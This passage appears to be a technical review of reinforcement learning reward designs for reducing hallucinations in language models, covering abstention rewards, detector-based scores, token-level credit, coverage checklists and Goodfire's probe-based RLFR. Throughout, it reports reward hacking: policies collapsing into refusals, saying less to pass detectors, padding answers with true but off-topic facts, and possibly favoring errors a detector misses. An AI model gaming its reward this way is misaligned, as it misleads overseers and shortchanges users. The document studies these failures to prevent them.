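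Suppose a group contains one abstention and one wrong answer. The binary reward gives both −1, so the policy learns nothing from them. The three-valued reward gives the abstention 0 and the wrong answer −1. Their advantages are then +1 and −1, so the policy becomes more likely to abstain on that question.

In a larger group, the abstention's advantage is positive if wrong answers outnumber right ones and negative if the reverse is true. The policy therefore learns to abstain on questions it usually gets wrong, without anyone labeling those questions in advance. The penalty for wrong answers is the one Kalai and colleagues proposed, with t set at 0.5, so a guess beats abstaining only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

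Changing the reward for abstaining moves that threshold. Wei and colleagues tried three values with Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents. All figures are percentages:

| Reward in training | A guess pays if p exceeds | Correct | Abstained | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 48.8 | 7.7 | 43.5 |
| Binary | 0 | 60.3 | 0.2 | 39.5 |
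| Three-valued, −0.5 for abstaining | 25 | 57.7 | 15.4 | 26.9 |
| Three-valued, 0 for abstaining | 50 | 56.6 | 24.0 | 19.4 |
| Three-valued, +0.5 for abstaining | 75 | 50.5 | 33.7 | 15.8 |

The results follow the thresholds closely. The binary reward gave the highest accuracy but almost eliminated abstention. Switching from the binary reward to a neutral one halved the hallucination rate and lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. On a subset of hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model trained with the neutral reward abstained on 84.5% and hallucinated on the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward hallucinated on nearly all of them.

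Wei and colleagues recommend the neutral reward because it gave the best truthfulness score, which they define as accuracy minus the hallucination rate. Like the neutral reward, that score counts an abstention as zero. If an abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would score higher, at 51.6 to 49.2. The right value depends on how much worse an error is for the user than no answer.

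Abstention also replaces some correct answers, especially when the model has no documents to consult. Without retrieval, the three-valued reward cut Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination rate on CRAG from 48.1% to 8.7%, but also lowered its accuracy from 30.6% to 24.9%. The binary reward raised accuracy to 35.3%, so the model could have answered more questions correctly.

Wei and colleagues also tried adding +1 to the three-valued reward for abstaining on unknown questions. Before training, they sampled 256 answers to each question and labeled the question unknown if all of them were wrong. This change raised the hallucination rate slightly, from 19.4% to 21.9%. They suspect that the labels went out of date as the model changed, whereas GRPO compares fresh answers at every step.

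Rewarding abstention too generously may lead a model to refuse nearly everything. KnowRL, one of the methods that Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce, gives +2 for a correct answer, +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so guessing earns a higher reward on average than abstaining only if the guess is more than two thirds likely to be right. In their runs, training collapsed into refusals whenever they used the published code's learning rate or skipped an initial stage of supervised training. Training remained stable when they included that stage and used other settings, so the reward alone did not cause the collapse. *CalibraRL* (2026) also ranks abstaining between correct and wrong answers, but varies the gaps between the rewards according to the model's confidence in each answer and the reliability of its group of answers to the question.

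### Using the detector's confidence as the score

Many detectors produce a probability before they produce a label. A developer can use it directly. If p_j is the detector's probability that claim j is hallucinated, a graded version of the share rule is

r = (1/T) · Σ (1 − p_j)

With a 50% cutoff, claims with probabilities of 5% and 45% would both pass and count the same. The graded reward distinguishes them. It also breaks ties between answers, so the policy can still learn from a group when the detector would give every answer the same label.

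The all-or-nothing rule also has a graded version, which multiplies the terms 1 − p_j instead of averaging them. If errors are independent, the product is the probability that the whole answer contains no errors. For ten claims with a 5% risk each, the average is 0.95 but the product is 0.60. Roit and colleagues also used a graded entailment reward.

These formulas make sense only if the detector is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the claims it rates at 30% risk are hallucinated. *Features as Rewards* (2026) argues that well-calibrated readings of a model's internal features can provide a frequent training signal using little compute. Goodfire, an interpretability company, applies the idea to a model that corrects or retracts its own claims. One probe scores the corrections and another the retractions, and these scores become the reward.

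A graded score can also make GRPO learn from noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so rewards of 0.94, 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. If four answers are equally good and the detector's scores differ at random by 0.01 or 0.02, GRPO still rewards one answer as clearly best and penalizes another as clearly worst. Rounding the scores would prevent some of this but bring back some of the ties.

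### Assigning the reward to the words that earned it

All the rewards described so far give a whole answer a single score, so basic GRPO penalizes correct words along with false ones. In the financial answers that Li, Guo and colleagues examined, hallucinated tokens made up only 2.8% of an answer on average.

The 2024 method by Wen and colleagues, called RLFH, addresses this by scoring each claim. The policy, which acts as its own checker, gives each claim one of five labels, from "correct" to "wrong", with separate labels for hedged claims and for claims that the documents can't settle. It also rates how informative the claim is, from 1 to 5. Two tables, which the researchers set by hand, convert these ratings into numbers f and g, and the claim's truthfulness reward is

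r_truth = f · |g|

For Qwen2.5-7B, f is 0.45 for a correct claim, −1.0 for one that the documents can't settle and −1.7 for a wrong one. Hedging changes f to 0.35 for a correct claim and −1.5 for a wrong one. The value of g is 1.0 for a claim with crucial information, 0.1 for a supplementary fact and −0.2 for a useless claim. An error about crucial information therefore lowers the reward much more than an error about a supplementary fact.

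Each sentence also earns an informativeness reward:

r_info = 1.2 · log(1 + max(−0.9, Σ g))

The sum is over the claims in the sentence. This term discourages the policy from refusing to answer or writing very little, and the logarithm makes each additional claim worth less than the one before.

Together the two terms set a threshold for making a claim, as the three-valued reward does for a whole answer. With the truthfulness term alone, and counting only the "correct" and "wrong" labels, making a crucial claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is at least 79% likely to be correct. The informativeness term adds 0.83 for the first crucial claim in a sentence, whether or not it is true, which lowers the threshold to about 40%. For the second, it adds only 0.49, so the threshold is about 56%. The balance between caution and guessing therefore depends heavily on numbers set by hand.

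A program finds the words in the answer that match the claim and attaches the truthfulness reward to their last token. PPO then passes credit back to earlier tokens, with less weight the farther away they are. The penalty for a false claim does not apply to accurate sentences that come after it.

Wen and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, and tested them on three sets of prompts. They also tried adding all the rewards into one number for the answer, or placing them at the end of each sentence. These are average FActScores, the share of facts in an answer that a checker finds supported:

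| Where the reward goes | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.638 | 0.639 |
| Whole answer | 0.651 | 0.647 |
| End of each sentence | 0.655 | 0.669 |
| End of each claim | 0.668 | 0.686 |

Finer placement helped both models modestly. Part of Qwen's gain came from saying less. It answered 59% of biography prompts, down from 73%, and its average number of correct facts fell from 20.9 to 17.5, while incorrect facts fell from 23.1 to 15.5. Llama did better on HotpotQA, where its correct facts rose from 4.6 to 6.2 per answer and its incorrect ones fell slightly.

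The choice of judge also affected length. When Llama judged its own claims during training, its biographies kept about 17 correct facts each. With a fixed Qwen or DeepSeek judge and the same method otherwise, they shrank to between 6 and 7 facts, or fewer. Under the same reward formula, a harsher or less accurate judge can push the policy much more strongly toward brevity.

BALTO, the method that Li, Guo and colleagues proposed, goes down to single words. Its detector first finds the unsupported claims, then marks the smallest part of each that is wrong. In the claim that "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", for instance, it marks only the figure. If an answer has N⁻ tokens marked as wrong and N⁺ tokens in supported claims, the advantages are

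A = −1 for each wrong token, N⁻/N⁺ for each supported token, and 0 for the rest

In an answer with 3 wrong tokens and 60 supported ones, each wrong token thus gets −1 and each supported token gets +0.05. The positive and negative rewards cancel, which is meant to move probability from false content to supported content without making the whole answer less likely. An answer with no errors gets zero everywhere, so the policy gains nothing from padding. In the four-answer example, the short, clean answer would no longer be favored, because BALTO doesn't compare answers with one another. The policy can still learn from a group in which every answer contains an error.

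Tests with the 8-billion-parameter model suggest the balance matters. On the financial questions, BALTO produced clean answers 92.5% of the time. Removing the positive advantages for supported tokens lowered that to 78.2% and made the answers less informative. With a fixed advantage of +1 for every supported token, which is closer to RLFH's approach, answers were more informative but only 49.6% were clean. Penalizing the whole false claim instead of the wrong words produced 82.4% clean answers.

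BALTO had the highest rate of clean answers in all six combinations of model and dataset. The DeepSeek judge also preferred its answers to those of the other reinforcement learning methods in 11 of 12 comparisons. But BALTO's answers still lost information. Li, Guo and colleagues multiply the rate of clean answers by an informativeness score that compares each answer with the untrained model's. On this combined measure, BALTO beat the untrained 8-billion-parameter model on all three datasets, but the untrained 4-billion-parameter model beat BALTO on two of them, scoring 62.2 to 53.3 on RAGTruth and 57.1 to 37.3 on the financial questions.

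## Combining the hallucination reward with helpfulness and other goals

A model penalized only for unsupported claims can raise its reward by saying less. In *From Refuse to Richness*, researchers at Peking University and Xiaomi trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model, with a reward of 1 when a judge found no unsupported sentence in an answer and 0 otherwise. The share of answers that passed rose from 20.6% to 51.2%, but the average answer shrank from 19.4 factual sentences to 8.6, and the average score for covering what the question called for fell from 0.364 to 0.163. In early runs, answers became much shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers added a fixed penalty for answers too short to judge.

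In *HARPO*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei (2026) found a similar loss. When they trained Qwen3-4B on a hallucination reward alone, the share of its summaries that their detector flagged fell from 7.3% to 0.7%. But the model's score on a general set of hard prompts also fell, from 11.2 to 5.3, and its creative-writing score fell from 17.0 to 9.7.

Rewarding coverage alone leads to the opposite problem, where the model says too much. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and rewarded each answer for the share of a checklist it covered. The answers grew longer and contained more errors and unnecessary material. A GPT-5.4 judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 10.6% of the time. A reward therefore needs both a hallucination score and some measure of how useful the answer is.

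### Sums, gates, thresholds and constraints

Let H be an answer's hallucination score and C its coverage, both between 0 and 1. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

R = w · H + (1 − w) · C

A gate gives credit for coverage only if the answer passes the detector. If H is 1 for an answer with no flagged sentence and 0 for every other answer, multiplying the scores produces a gate:

R = H · C

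Suppose one answer has 20 sentences, of which one is unsupported, and a coverage of 0.8. Another has four sentences, all supported, and a coverage of 0.3. Their rewards depend on the formula and on whether H is all-or-nothing or the share of sentences supported:

| Formula | Long answer, one unsupported sentence | Short answer, no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum, all-or-nothing H | 0.40 | 0.65 |
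| Gate | 0 | 0.30 |
| Equal-weight sum, H as share supported | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Product, H as share supported | 0.76 | 0.30 |

With an all-or-nothing H, even the sum favors the short answer. With equal weights, every clean answer scores at least 0.5 and every flawed one at most 0.5, so better coverage can never make up for an error. The sum differs from the gate mainly in that it still ranks flawed answers by coverage, while the gate gives them all zero. If every answer in a GRPO group has an error, the gate provides no training signal, while the sum trains the policy to cover more. But the sum ignores the number of errors, because H is zero whether an answer has one unsupported sentence or ten.

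In this example, grading H matters more than whether the terms are added or multiplied, since both graded formulas favor the long answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found a related difference in models trained to write shorter answers. If the main reward is binary, multiplying it by a length term is equivalent to a gate. With graded rewards, multiplication shortened the answers while preserving the main reward, whereas hard thresholds made the answers too short. The paper also warns that a plain sum lets a policy increase its total reward by improving one term while the other gets slightly worse.

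Ryu and colleagues use a harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. With equal weights it is

R = 2PC / (P + C)

where P is the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary. If every sentence in the example is necessary, the long answer scores 0.87 and the short one 0.46. To judge necessity, a language model matches sentences to the points on the checklist. Each point carries one unit of credit, which the sentences that address it share equally. Repeating a point therefore gives each sentence less credit, and sentences with too little credit count as unnecessary. With this reward, coverage stayed about the same as under the coverage-only reward, and the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 68.0% of the time.

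Thresholds can keep several qualities above a minimum. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) gives an answer −1 if its format is wrong or if its score for relevance, verifiability or faithfulness is too low. Otherwise the reward is

R = Σ (z_k − ε)

where z_k is 1 if claim k is correct and 0 if not, and ε is a small cost per claim. Adding a claim raises the expected reward only if its chance of being correct is greater than ε. The formula rewards long answers with many correct claims, and the relevance threshold is meant to stop the policy from filling them with unrelated facts.

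A fixed penalty within a summed reward is a middle option between a plain sum and a gate. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to review scientific papers using a reward that sums four terms: similarity to a human review, format, search behavior and citations. If any cited paper is missing from the log of what the model retrieved, the whole review loses a point. The other terms still count, so the policy can learn from a review with a fabricated citation. The average score for genuine citations rose from −0.82 before training to 0.86 after.

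The weights in all these formulas are hard to choose in advance, because nobody knows how much coverage a given weight will cost. With a constraint, the developer sets a limit instead, such as at most 5% unsupported claims, and training finds the weight. *LACONIC* (2026) describes the standard method, in which the policy's reward is

R = r − λc

Here r is the reward for the task, c is the cost to be limited, and λ is the weight. The trainer raises λ when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average cost is below. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) alternates these adjustments with GRPO updates to train a model that writes database queries. In *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025), which limits harmful answers, λ rose because the model exceeded the limit, then fell once the model was within it.

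These three papers limit length, query properties and harm rather than hallucination. Goodfire constrains the balance between corrections and retractions in its self-correcting model. A limit on unsupported claims would not prevent short answers by itself, since an answer with no claims meets any limit, so the task reward r would still have to give credit for content.

### Precision, detail and relevance

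*Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a Meta paper published at the ICML 2026 conference, uses a sum of three terms. If an answer has T claims, of which VeriScore finds S supported, the reward is

R = S/(T+1) + λ · log(1+S) + μ · W

The first term measures precision, and the second measures detail, with less credit for each additional supported claim. W, which represents relevance and general quality, is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

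The researchers added W because a policy can score well on precision and detail without answering the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. First, the model wrote ten answers with reasoning for each of 3,000 prompts, and they fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then trained it with GRPO on about 4,000 other prompts, using four answers per prompt. Running VeriScore's searches and model calls in parallel cut the time to check an answer from two minutes to under five seconds.

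The researchers also varied the weights. These are averages over six test sets, and the win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's:

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
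| Precision, detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

The paper warns that rewarding precision leads to short answers, but here the precision reward increased the number of supported claims. The policy exploited the reward by making its answers less relevant rather than shorter. The extra 1 in the denominator slightly favors answers with more claims, which may partly explain the increase. There was also more room to add claims, because GRPO started from a fine-tuned model that averaged only 17.5 supported claims.

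Adding the detail term without the relevance term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but GPT-4o judged the answers worse. The model was adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Anyone choosing by factuality scores alone would have picked this model as the best.

The main model's reward combines precision and relevance, with the detail weight λ set to zero. With the relevance weight μ at 0.1, winning the judge's comparison adds about as much reward as ten percentage points of precision. Training lowered the model's hallucination rate, the share of its claims that VeriScore does not support, from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the model made 23% more supported claims. Raising λ to 0.1 brought back some of the padding. At that weight, going from 20 to 40 supported claims adds 0.067 to the reward, nearly as much as seven points of precision.

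The offline version of the method, trained with direct preference optimization on pairs that differed in precision, reached almost the same precision (67.8%) but a win rate of only 37.8%. Online training on precision alone had a win rate of 43.5%, and adding the relevance term raised that to 54.4%. The relevance term seems to have raised the win rate more than the move to online training did.

No humans checked these results, and VeriScore supplied both the training reward and the factuality scores. The researchers reduced the overlap by using different models to extract and check claims in the final tests, and a stronger judge for the win rates. Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce the method but didn't get the joint gain in precision and detail. Precision on biographies rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, while the number of supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. They used a tenth of the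 original training steps and updated only a small set of added weights, so their result is weak evidence about the full method. Even with the relevance term, 36% of their version's biographies contained claims that were supported but off-topic.

### A checklist for each question

A relevance judge says which of two answers is better, but its verdict doesn't identify the missing facts. *From Refuse to Richness* therefore gives each question a rubric, a checklist of the information that a good answer should contain. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each write one, and a third model merges them into a list of at most 25 points, some required and some optional. If an answer covers r_c of r_t required points and o_c of o_t optional ones, its coverage is

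C = 0.8 · r_c/r_t if any required point is missing

C = 0.8 + 0.2 · o_c/o_t if none is

An answer with six of eight required points scores 0.6, and optional points add nothing until it has all eight.

The researchers compared five rewards, training a model with each on the same 4,000 prompts, half with documents and half without. In the formulas below, G is 1 if every factual sentence is supported and 0 otherwise, S is the number of supported sentences, and W is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model.

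Two language models judged the answers on four tests of grounding, and the researchers averaged the results. They also tested the models on CL-bench, a set of other tasks scored with checklists, and on creative writing, where GPT-4.1 compared each answer with one from a fixed model. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
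|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.214 | 0.459 | 16.0 | 0.126 | 0.208 |
| G | 0.412 | 0.334 | 11.7 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| G + 0.1 log(1+S) + 0.1W | 0.308 | 0.418 | 19.9 | 0.131 | 0.206 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.258 | 0.480 | 23.0 | 0.135 | 0.180 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 0.273 | 0.499 | 24.9 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.097 | 0.546 | 36.0 | 0.159 | 0.376 |

Rewarding only grounding nearly doubled the share of fully grounded answers, but coverage fell by more than a quarter and the creative-writing score by almost half. Training on prompts that came with documents rewarded caution, which apparently carried over to tasks where caution has little value. Rewarding only coverage more than doubled the number of factual sentences per answer, and fewer than one in ten answers was fully grounded.

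The three-part sum was the only reward that improved on the untrained model in all these respects, but it raised grounding by only 6 points, compared with 20 when grounding was the only reward. About 73% of the resulting model's answers still contained at least one unsupported sentence, which may be too many for a developer whose main aim is to eliminate hallucinations.

The researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, without adjusting the weights:

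| Reward | Fully grounded | Coverage | Factual sentences | CL-bench | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.206 | 0.364 | 19.4 | 0.064 | 0.046 |
| G | 0.512 | 0.163 | 8.6 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| G + 0.1 log(1+S) + 0.1W | 0.496 | 0.223 | 8.9 | 0.025 | 0.024 |
| 0.5G + 0.5C | 0.499 | 0.457 | 17.3 | 0.075 | 0.028 |
| 0.5G + 0.4C + 0.1W | 0.382 | 0.461 | 17.8 | 0.095 | 0.058 |
| C | 0.149 | 0.528 | 34.5 | 0.092 | 0.056 |

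The broad pattern was the same, but the checklist worked much better here. Rewarding the equal-weight sum of grounding and coverage produced almost as many fully grounded answers as rewarding grounding alone, with nearly three times the coverage. Adding the small relevance term lowered grounding by 12 points and barely changed coverage.

The relevance term did improve creative writing. Training made both models better at it when the sum included the relevance term, but worse when it didn't. So the checklist restored the missing facts, but protecting writing ability required a judge of overall quality. The DeepSeek model was weak at creative writing in any case, and even its best version won fewer than 6% of comparisons.

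Much of the improvement came from questions with documents. On FACTS Grounding, where the model answers from a supplied text, one of the judges rated 46% of Qwen3-4B's answers fully grounded before training and 61% after training with the three-part sum. Coverage rose from 0.65 to 0.79. On biographies written from memory, fewer than 1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were fully grounded after training with any of the five rewards. The researchers attribute this to gaps in the model's knowledge, which this training doesn't fill.

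The reward with the logarithm adapts the one in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*. In both models, it left coverage lower than before training, which the researchers take as evidence that general measures of detail and relevance cannot replace a checklist. But they replaced the original precision term, which is a proportion, with the all-or-nothing G, and they gave the detail term a nonzero weight, while the original paper's main model sets that weight to zero. Since all-or-nothing scoring favors short answers, this comparison may understate how well the original reward would do.

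### A checklist from the model's own knowledge

A checklist written by stronger models can require facts that the policy doesn't know, and the policy may then invent them. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, from Baidu, avoids this by building the checklist from the policy's own starting model. The method, called KLCF, has the starting model answer each training question, extracts the claims and checks them against a copy of Wikipedia. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the checklist for that question. KLCF also uses both the supported and refuted claims to train a second model that estimates the probability that a claim is true.

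During reinforcement learning, a judge labels each point on the checklist as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Recall is the share of all points that are consistent. Precision counts only the points that the answer mentions, and is the share of those that are consistent. The truthfulness score is the average probability, according to the second model, that the claims in the answer are true. The factual part of the reward is a weighted sum:

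R_fact = κ · recall + λ · precision + μ · truthfulness

The three weights add up to 1. The full reward also includes a small term from a general preference model, a penalty for very long answers and a penalty for the wrong format. Scoring an answer this way took 2.0 seconds, compared with 10.9 for VeriScore when both ran their steps in parallel.

The researchers tried several sets of weights with Qwen2.5-14B. In these results, LongWiki is a set of questions that call for long answers, and its recall compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32. The win rate compares answers on LongFact, another such set, with those of the untrained model:

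| Recall, precision, truthfulness weights | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone raised precision by 29 points but cut recall by almost half. Giving checklist recall a weight of one quarter kept recall slightly above its starting level, though precision was 17 points lower than with truthfulness alone. Recall barely changed when its weight was between a quarter and a third, but fell by more than a third when the weight dropped to zero. Even a modest reward for coverage may therefore prevent most of the loss in recall.

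Rewarding truthfulness alone did not reduce content on LongFact, where recall rose slightly from 0.614 to 0.633, although the judge still preferred the untrained model's answers. The very high win rates in the upper rows are less impressive than they look, because the opponent was a base model with no chat training and only ten examples to imitate. In a fairer test that started from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a finished chat model, KLCF raised LongWiki recall from 0.548 to 0.708 and precision from 0.548 to 0.580, so most of the gain was in coverage.

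Training on the KLCF checklist alone lowered LongWiki precision by only about one point, whereas the checklist-only reward in *From Refuse to Richness* more than halved Qwen3-4B's share of fully grounded answers. This fits the idea that a checklist is safer if the model already knows the facts on it. However, KLCF's checklist reward also penalizes contradictions, and the two papers measure support differently, so the source of the checklist may not be the main cause of the difference. KLCF's checklist also has the disadvantage of giving no credit for useful facts that the starting model did not mention.

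### Faithfulness and creative writing

Creative writing makes the conflict sharper, because a story should contain things that no document supports. HARPO trains one model for both kinds of task. Its detector, a version of Qwen3-4B, marks unsupported spans in an answer and also compares pieces of writing. If the detector marks nothing, the hallucination score is 1. Otherwise it is minus the share of the answer's text that the detector marked. The total reward is

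R = R_hallu + [nothing marked] · R_writing

The bracket is 1 if the detector flagged nothing and 0 otherwise, so good writing adds no reward to an answer with a flagged span. Unlike a pure gate, this formula still distinguishes among flagged answers, because it penalizes an answer less when less of its text is flagged.

HARPO also changes the mix of training data over time. Creative prompts make up 95% of the data at the start, and the share falls smoothly to 5% at the end. Yu and colleagues compared the method with simpler rewards and other data orders. The first two columns give the percentage of Qwen3-4B's summaries and answers to questions that the detector flagged, and the last two are scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers:

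| Training | Summaries flagged | Answers flagged | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.34 | 3.29 | 16.95 | 11.16 |
| Hallucination reward only | 0.72 | 0.98 | 9.74 | 5.29 |
| Writing reward only | 24.31 | 2.66 | 43.35 | 11.45 |
| Average of the two rewards | 3.73 | 0.90 | 28.83 | 5.63 |
| Gate, creative data first (HARPO) | 1.08 | 1.02 | 27.54 | 12.35 |
| Gate, random order | 4.09 | 1.17 | 23.65 | – |
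| Gate, creative data last | 9.64 | 1.72 | 34.30 | – |

Training with HARPO produced far fewer flagged summaries and a much higher score on hard prompts than training on the average of the two rewards, but slightly worse results on the other two measures. Yu and colleagues also trained four other Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and found that HARPO lowered both flag rates and raised both writing scores for all four.

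The gate may not be the reason for this result. With the data in random order, the gated reward did worse than the simple average on all three measures that Yu and colleagues report for it. The order of the data had a large effect by itself, and the policy did best on whatever it was trained on last. Even with the gate, putting creative data last produced more flagged summaries than no training at all. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

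The flag rates come from the same detector that supplied the reward. In a test on human-labelled summaries, it flagged only 61% of the summaries that contained a hallucination, so the true hallucination rates are probably higher than the flag rates, especially if training favored the errors the detector misses.

### Why the studies disagree about gates and sums

*From Refuse to Richness* attributes thin answers to all-or-nothing gates and recommends a sum, while HARPO recommends a gate. The papers disagree less than these recommendations suggest. *From Refuse to Richness* tests no reward that multiplies grounding by coverage. Its results show that an all-or-nothing grounding reward is harmful when it is the only or dominant term, but all three sums with G contain that same term. HARPO's results do not separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the data order.

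The starting models also differed in how often their answers passed the detector. On HARPO's tests, 93% of Qwen3-4B's summaries and 97% of its answers passed before training, so the gate would have been open nearly all the time and the policy could have learned about writing from almost every answer. Only 21% of the longer answers in *From Refuse to Richness* passed. If each answer passes with that probability, about 15% of groups of eight contain no passing answer, and the policy learns nothing from those groups under a pure gate. The real share would be higher because failures cluster on hard questions.

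The pass rate also determines whether a summed reward encourages the model to say more. Suppose an added sentence would raise coverage by 0.1 and has an 80% chance of being supported. Under the equal-weight sum with an all-or-nothing G, the extra coverage raises the reward by 0.05. The risk of an unsupported sentence lowers the expected reward by 0.1p, where p is the probability that the answer would pass without the new sentence. Adding the sentence therefore increases the expected reward only if p is below 50%. The sum would encourage the addition in Qwen3-4B's long answers, where p is around 21%, but discourage it in HARPO's short summaries, where p is around 93%.

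Under the gate, p cancels out. Adding the sentence multiplies the chance of a clean answer by 0.8 and raises the coverage from C to C + 0.1, so it increases the expected reward only if C is below 0.4. A gate thus encourages additions while coverage is low and discourages them once it is higher, however many errors the answer already has. This calculation is simplified, but it shows why neither formula always leads to more cautious answers. It also suggests why the summed rewards in *From Refuse to Richness* improved grounding so little with Qwen3-4B. Most answers already contained an error, so another one did not lower the reward.

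The right strictness for a correctness gate may also depend on the stage of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compared reward structures for a model that uses tools to answer questions. Its full method, which adapts the gate during training, worked better than a plain sum of rewards with no gate, but a gate with a constant weight did worst of all the variants tested. A gate that suits a model late in training, when most answers pass, may be too strict at the start.

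Running the detector on several answers to each prompt before training can help a developer choose between a gate and a graded score. If nearly all the answers pass, a gate loses little information and prevents good writing from compensating for a flagged error. If most fail, a graded score, such as the share of claims supported, is a safer start because a second error in an answer still lowers the reward.

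## Rewards read from the model's own activations

Computing rewards with probes takes little compute because probes read activations, the internal numbers that a model already computes as it processes each token. In February 2026 Goodfire published *Features as Rewards*, which uses probes to reward Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google chat model with 12 billion parameters, during training. The method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains the model to correct or withdraw claims that a probe has flagged.

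### Why activations can reveal an error that the text hides

A chat model can state a guessed date as confidently as one it has learned well. Readers can't tell the two apart from the text, but the model may have produced them differently, and its activations can carry traces of that difference. A probe trained on enough labeled examples can learn to detect those traces.

Goodfire's announcement of *Features as Rewards* offers three possible reasons why a model might not use this information even if its activations contain it. The model may not clearly distinguish tasks that call for facts from fiction writing, which it has also learned. Post-training may have favored confident answers, much as Kalai and colleagues argue. The parts of the network that check a fact may also be poorly connected to the parts that choose the words. These are conjectures, but one experiment supports the basic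 idea.

The researchers had untrained Gemma generate up to 256 attempts at dealing with each flagged claim, then selected one either by probe score or by Gemma's own written 1-to-10 ratings. Averaged over three runs, a single attempt resolved 17% of the claims that the probe had rightly flagged. Choosing among 256 attempts raised this to 34% with probe scores and 22% with Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, using such written ratings as the training reward made the policy hallucinate more. The comparison favors the probes, which were trained on more than 600,000 graded attempts, while Gemma had no training as a grader. A judge fine-tuned on the same grades would make a fairer comparison.

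Probes of this kind may also miss a falsehood that a model has learned as firmly as a fact, because the model's activations might look the same for both.

### How RLFR works

To get training labels for the probes, Goodfire had Gemma answer about 21,000 prompts from LongFact++, a set of questions that call for long, detailed answers on subjects such as medicine, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, extracted the claims from the answers and checked each one twice using web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as unresolved. This produced labels for about 5 million claims, of which 23% were unsupported.

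Goodfire used the labels to train two monitoring probes. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is hallucinated. On held-out answers, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random hallucinated claim higher than a random non-hallucinated one 94% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes an answer, and the monitoring probes flag any claim with an estimated hallucination probability of at least 70%. The policy then receives a new prompt containing the flagged claim and an instruction to maintain, correct or retract it in a short continuation. It makes 32 attempts for each claim. Two more probes grade these attempts, one for corrections and one for retractions, and the algorithm computes advantages within each group of 32.

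One test answer stated that the European Commission had blocked Siemens from acquiring Alstom's rail-signalling business in 2005. The trained policy added that it was not aware of a blocked acquisition in that year and told the user to check the source. The Commission actually blocked the merger in 2019, so Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. To count as a correction, the addition would have had to give the right year.

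RLFR rewards only these attempts. It never directly rewards the policy for writing a more accurate initial answer, so any improvement in initial accuracy is a side effect.

### The reward and the 60:40 constraint

*Features as Rewards* describes the reward as a product:

r = legibility × relevance × probe score

The untrained Gemma judges the first two, and the probe score is the estimated probability that the attempt succeeded. To count as relevant, an attempt must name the specific error and, if it is a correction, give a specific replacement. The implementation differs slightly from a pure product. Illegible or badly formatted attempts get −0.2, vague ones and those that maintain the claim get 0, and all others get their probe score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95.

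Retracting a claim is much easier than correcting it. When the untrained model tried to correct unsupported claims, Gemini judged that it had fixed only 15% of them, but 69% of its retractions withdrew the right thing. A policy rewarded by probe scores alone might therefore retract nearly everything. To prevent this, Goodfire set a target of 60 corrections to 40 retractions and gave retractions a lower reward. If s is the retraction probe's score,

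r = 0.65 · (s − λ)

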